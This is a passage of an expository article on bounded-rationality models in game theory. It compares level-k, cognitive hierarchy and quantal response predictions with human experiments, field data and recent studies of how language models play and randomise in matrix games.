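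Li and Deng interpret the resulting constant changes of strategy as a form of trade, although the agents in their game exchange nothing. The game also lacks an equilibrium largely because agents are not allowed to choose a sequence at random. If each agent tossed a coin once and then showed the same side forever, neither could improve its expected payoff. Their result therefore gives reason to expect instability from agents that settle on predictable patterns, but little reason to expect it from agents that can randomise.

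### Costs or restrictions?

A restriction is a special case of a cost. Ben-Sasson and colleagues point out that Neyman's limit on the size of automata is equivalent to a cost that is zero up to the limit and infinite above it. Costs can therefore be used to model everything that restrictions can, as well as players who think harder when more is at stake.

For organisations, a cost is usually more realistic than a restriction. The smaller Texas power companies could have bid well, but they would have needed a trading desk that cost millions of dollars. A restriction better describes a device with fixed memory or a person who has to answer before a deadline.

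An equilibrium may not exist in a restricted game if the players cannot randomise, or in a game with costs if randomising is too costly. Restrictions can also leave a player with no best reply. In *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) consider players who may use any program that runs in polynomial time. For a player trying to break a code, there may always be another program that runs slightly longer and does slightly better. Halpern, Pass and Seeman therefore require only that strategies be very nearly best replies. With a suitable cost for time, the gain from running longer would eventually be too small to justify the added cost.

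The main disadvantage of using costs is that the modeller has to make more choices. A limit on automata requires a measure of complexity and one number for each player. A model with costs also requires a cost for every level of complexity and a decision about whether randomising is free. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a modeller can turn almost any behaviour into an equilibrium by making everything else costly enough. They reply that people do stick to strategies they know are not the best, because changing is too much trouble. This is true, but predicting when people will do so requires measuring the costs separately, as in the experiment with a round counter.

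### Deciding how much to think

In an example from Halpern and Pass, a player is shown a very large number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. Passing is best if finding the answer costs more than $1. But to know whether it does, the player has to work out how much each way of testing the number would cost, which also takes thought. If this thought has a cost in the model too, the player has to decide how much of it is worthwhile, and so on without end.

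Halpern and Pass stop this regress by assuming that players already know how every program performs and what it costs, and can choose the best one at no cost. In a large game, choosing the best program may be harder than the problem the costs were meant to make realistic. Restricted games, as noted earlier, have the same difficulty.

One way to avoid most of the problem is to give players only a few options and let them learn from experience which is best, as Compte and Postlewaite do. Ben-Sasson and colleagues have their chess players compare two programs, and admit that they could not analyse a version with every possible chess strategy.

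Halpern and Pass suggest making thinking one of the player's options. The player would start with a few well-understood programs and could either use one or spend time looking for others and estimating their costs. A chess player similarly searches for interesting moves and eventually stops. But the model has to take the player's rule for when to stop as given. This is reasonable if the rule comes from long experience with similar problems, but much less so if the game is unfamiliar.

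## Which models best predict how people and AI agents play?

Models with automata or complexity costs show which outcomes could be stable, but often too many outcomes qualify to give a prediction. Economists who want to forecast how people will play usually turn to simpler models. Nash equilibrium requires players to choose best replies and to have correct beliefs about each other, and each simpler model drops one of these requirements.

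### Three ways to relax equilibrium

A variant of matching pennies shows how the models differ. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published an experiment with it in 2001. Row wants to match, Column wants to avoid matching, and one of Row's prizes is unusually large:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row: bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays top half the time, because only then is Column indifferent between left and right. Column plays left one time in eight, which makes Row indifferent. Oddly, the size of Row's large prize affects only Column's behaviour. If the prize were 2 instead of 8, Row would still play top half the time.

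The level-k model gives each player a number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent and usually chooses at random. A level-k player expects everyone else to be at level k − 1 and plays a best reply:

aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁)

A level-1 Row expects Column to play left half the time, so top would earn 4.5 on average and bottom 1.5, and Row plays top. A level-1 Column is indifferent and tosses a coin. At level 2, Row still plays top, and Column plays right to avoid matching. A level-3 Row expects Column to play right and switches to bottom.

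Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead let players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A player who takes k steps believes that the share of opponents taking h steps, for each h below k, is

f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)).

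With τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of players take no steps of reasoning and choose at random. All the other Row players choose top, because even the most sophisticated expect Column to play left more than one time in eight. The model therefore predicts that 89 percent of Row players choose top.

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, keeps correct beliefs but allows mistakes. As with the attacker in the patrol example, each action has a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is its expected payoff. Here both players make mistakes, and each correctly anticipates the other's. If Row plays top with probability p and Column plays left with probability q, both of these equations must hold:

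p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(8q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(1 − 2p)))

As λ grows, the players approach the Nash equilibrium. The predictions are:

| Model | Row plays top | Column plays left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Level 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Level 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Level 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 84% | 33% |
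| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 3 | 76% | 17% |

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports that 96 percent of Row players in the experiment chose top. Nash equilibrium's prediction for Row is far off, while the cognitive hierarchy model's is fairly close. Quantal response equilibrium predicts the right direction, but no value of λ raises its prediction for top above 85 percent.

Playing top is not necessarily a mistake. If Column plays left 28 percent of the time, as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts, Row earns an average of about 2.95 from top and about 1.72 from bottom.

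### Why equilibrium fails in one game and works in another

Camerer and colleagues wanted one model for games where equilibrium predicts well and games where it predicts badly. Their example of a game where it predicts badly is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should guess more than 67, so nobody who realises this should guess more than 45, and so on down to zero, the only equilibrium. In experiments the average is typically between 20 and 35. Their cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts about 33. If the same group keeps playing, its average moves towards zero.

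In the second example, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is very close to the equilibrium number, even when people play only once. Suppose there are 100 players and room for 40. With τ = 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy predicts:

| Steps | Players | Entrants they expect | Number who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | No expectation | 11 |
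| 1 | 33 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 13 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 41 or 42 | 0 |

The total is 41, almost exactly the equilibrium number, although most of these players wrongly predict what the others will do. Players who take two steps fill the gap left by those who take one. The match is worse with room for 30, where the model predicts 36 entrants. But the example shows that behaviour close to equilibrium is weak evidence that players reasoned their way there.

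Camerer and colleagues found that values of τ, the average number of reasoning steps players take in the cognitive hierarchy model, between 1 and 2 explain the results of nearly 100 games. The median estimate across 24 guessing-game data sets was 1.61.

### More than 90,000 decisions

Earlier comparisons of these models relied on small collections of games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, randomly generated 1,208 two-by-two games with payoffs from 1 to 50. Each game counts once from each player's side, which gives 2,416 decision problems. Through an online platform, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 of these problems, making 93,460 choices in all. They faced a new opponent every time and received no feedback until the end. One game, picked at random, determined a bonus of up to 50 cents.

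The researchers also trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, without any theory of how people reason. They used its accuracy to estimate how much of people's behaviour a model could hope to predict. A model's completeness is

(error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network).

The results were:

| Model | Completeness |
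|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with quantal response and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise that depends on the game | 96% |
| A mixture of levels, with levels and noise that depend on the game | 97% |

In the last two models, neural networks use the payoffs to estimate how noisy people will be in each game, but the formulas for turning beliefs into choices stay the same. This makes the models easier to interpret than a network that predicts choices directly from payoffs.

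The gap between 22 and 82 percent doesn't isolate the effect of limited reasoning, because the second model also allows for random mistakes and risk aversion. A theory that doesn't allow for mistakes will predict badly whenever people make them. The experiment also measured first reactions. People had no chance to learn, and little money depended on any one choice.

### Do people play less rationally in complex games?

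Letting noise depend on the game improves predictions because people find a best reply more reliably in some games than in others. *Hybrid model reveals people act less rationally in complex games*, a forum post about the study, describes an easy game where each player chooses between a good option and a bad one. Each gets 70 if both choose the good option and 10 if both choose the bad one. If only one chooses the good option, that player gets 20 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore gets more from the good option, whatever the other does.

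For a harder case, suppose top earns Row 20 if Column goes left and 30 if Column goes right, while bottom earns Row 35 if Column goes left and 16 if Column goes right. Column always does better with left, so Row should play bottom. But a Row player who treats Column's choice as a coin toss expects an average of 25 from top and 25.5 from bottom, and has little reason to prefer either.

Zhu and colleagues combined several such features into a complexity index, including how many steps of reasoning equilibrium requires, how hard the options are to compare, and how much the payoffs vary. In games that scored high on the index, people's choices responded less to a given difference in expected payoff.

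The researchers then gave 500 new games to 1,008 new participants and asked them how sure they were of each choice. People again responded less to payoffs in the more complex games. They also took longer and were less sure, but the complexity index correlated only weakly with time (0.23) and uncertainty (0.24), accounting for about 5 or 6 percent of the variation in each.

Even the most complex of these games has only four cells and eight payoffs, and the forum post describes them as simple in some sense. Heads-up limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁴ decision points. If people struggle to find a best reply in a two-by-two table, beginners are unlikely to find one in a game that size. This is an extrapolation, though, because people playing a large game may have years of experience, help from colleagues or software, none of which the experiment allowed. Zhu and colleagues also left out every game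 without a pure-strategy equilibrium, so their results don't cover matching pennies and its variants.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) tests a model called the Intuitive Gamer on matches between people in unfamiliar games. Other people watched the matches and predicted the next move. The model and these observers assigned about the same probability to the moves that players actually made.

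### Prediction or curve fitting?

Behavioural models have adjustable parameters and Nash equilibrium has none, so critics suspect that the behavioural models do better because they are fitted to the data after the fact. In the first game in this section, raising τ from 1.5 to 2.5 is enough to move the cognitive hierarchy model's prediction for top from 89 to 96 percent, the share Goeree and Holt observed. A researcher who chose a new τ for every game would be describing the results rather than predicting them.

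Camerer and colleagues suggest using the same value, τ = 1.5, for all games that nobody has tested yet. They also checked whether the Poisson formula was too restrictive by letting seven shares of players vary freely. In four of five data sets, the formula's log likelihood was less than 1 percent worse than that of the version with free shares.

The completeness scores come from a stricter test. Zhu and colleagues divided their data into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them and measured its error on the tenth, repeating this for each part. A model that had only memorised the nine parts would do badly on the tenth, so the 82 percent score measures prediction, as do the higher scores of the models with many more parameters. The later experiment also tested the complexity index on games that had not been used to construct it. But the same procedure generated the old and new games, so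 neither test shows how well the models would predict much larger games.

The behaviour of level-0 players is a less obvious source of flexibility. In the game with the large prize, a level-0 Row who goes for the biggest payoff plays top. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, note that richer level-0 rules can greatly improve predictions. But a flexible rule may contain hidden reasoning about the opponent, which would make the count of reasoning steps meaningless. They define a class of rules that reduce each outcome to a single number before choosing, and prove that no such rule can reproduce strategic reasoning. A modeller who keeps to this class can fit level 0 to data without letting strategic reasoning into it.

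### Where people come close to equilibrium

In a Swedish lottery, many people played a game whose equilibrium is hard to compute. Players picked positive whole numbers, and the lowest number that only one person had picked won. Picking 1 is attractive, but other players want to pick it too. With three players and the numbers 1 to 3, each player in equilibrium picks 1 about 46 percent of the time and 2 and 3 about 27 percent each. With many more players, the calculation is much harder than anyone would attempt before buying a ticket.

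*Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011) reports that play converged towards equilibrium to a surprising degree, both in a lottery and in a smaller laboratory version. In an earlier version of the paper, *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, Wang and Östling report that people in early rounds picked very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round ones. A cognitive hierarchy model with quantal responses explains the main departures from equilibrium, some of which shrank as people learned.

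Penalty kicks in football are a simpler test. Suppose a kicker who shoots left scores 60 percent of the time if the goalkeeper dives that way and 95 percent otherwise. For shots to the right, the figures are 70 and 90 percent. In equilibrium the kicker shoots left 36 percent of the time, the goalkeeper dives left 45 percent of the time, and the kicker scores about 79 percent of the time on either side. Researchers can therefore compare the kicker's success rates on the two sides. If one is higher, the kicker should shoot to that side more often.

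Foster cites studies by Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) and by Palacios-Huerta (2003) as evidence that professional penalty takers come closer to the equilibrium mix than laboratory subjects do. Research on professional tennis players also supports this pattern. In laboratory games, a group's overall frequencies often approach equilibrium while individual players depart from it.

The lottery players and the footballers each played one game repeatedly, and each decision was a simple choice of one number or one side of the goal. People can learn what works in such games without calculating an equilibrium. The results are good evidence for equilibrium among experienced players of simple games, but they provide little evidence about large games in which the same situation rarely comes up twice.

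### Language models as players

Researchers have given many of the same games to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have all since replaced. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium requires paper half the time, both people and models chose the three moves about equally often. The models adapted to their opponents less well than people did. One simple program usually repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. On average, people finished about six wins ahead of this program, and the models finished about six behind.

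In November 2026, Foster reported how Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 played Goeree and Holt's game. These models were recent but not the most capable then available. When they reasoned before answering, each played top in at least 95 percent of its replies, much as people had.

Difficulty in computing the equilibrium does not explain this. Foster read a sample of the replies. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and every one from Haiku as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then gave a reason for picking a single action. The models also failed when the prompt told them which probabilities to use. If one action was supposed to be more likely, Haiku and Gemini chose it every time.

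A tool that supplies random numbers largely solved this second problem, reducing the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game itself, Haiku and Luna used the tool in most decisions, and an opponent who knew their habits would have gained nothing measurable. Against the other four models, such an opponent could have earned 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff. Some of the four often ignored the tool, and Nemotron used it but still played the wrong mixture as Column.

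Language models can also reason through many more steps than people usually take. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In one of their games, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player gets 24 more for naming exactly two less than the opponent, or 8 more for exactly one less. If a level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player should name 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

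When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models stayed accurate through all ten steps. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves. They erred by taking the wrong number of steps, not by miscalculating best replies.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that language models may succeed in famous games through memory rather than reasoning, because the solutions appear thousands of times in their training text. Zhang and Sarkar therefore changed the payoffs of well-known games and built a new five-player game.

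Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested older models on all 144 types of two-by-two game. Two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1 played much like people, at about level 1, while GPT-OSS, which reasons before answering, played at about level 2. The first three also departed further from the theoretical choice as games became more complex, to nearly the same degree as people. But when the researchers controlled for how strongly the payoffs favoured that choice, this pattern was clear only for Llama. Weak incentives may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of complexity.

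Language models can also be used to predict how people play. In *General Social Agents* (2025), a group of AI agents with instructions based on theories of strategic behaviour predicted people's first choices better than the cognitive hierarchy in 64 percent of games, and better than Nash equilibrium in 62 percent. More capable models will not necessarily predict better. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that beyond a certain size, models reason towards equilibrium and away from how people play.
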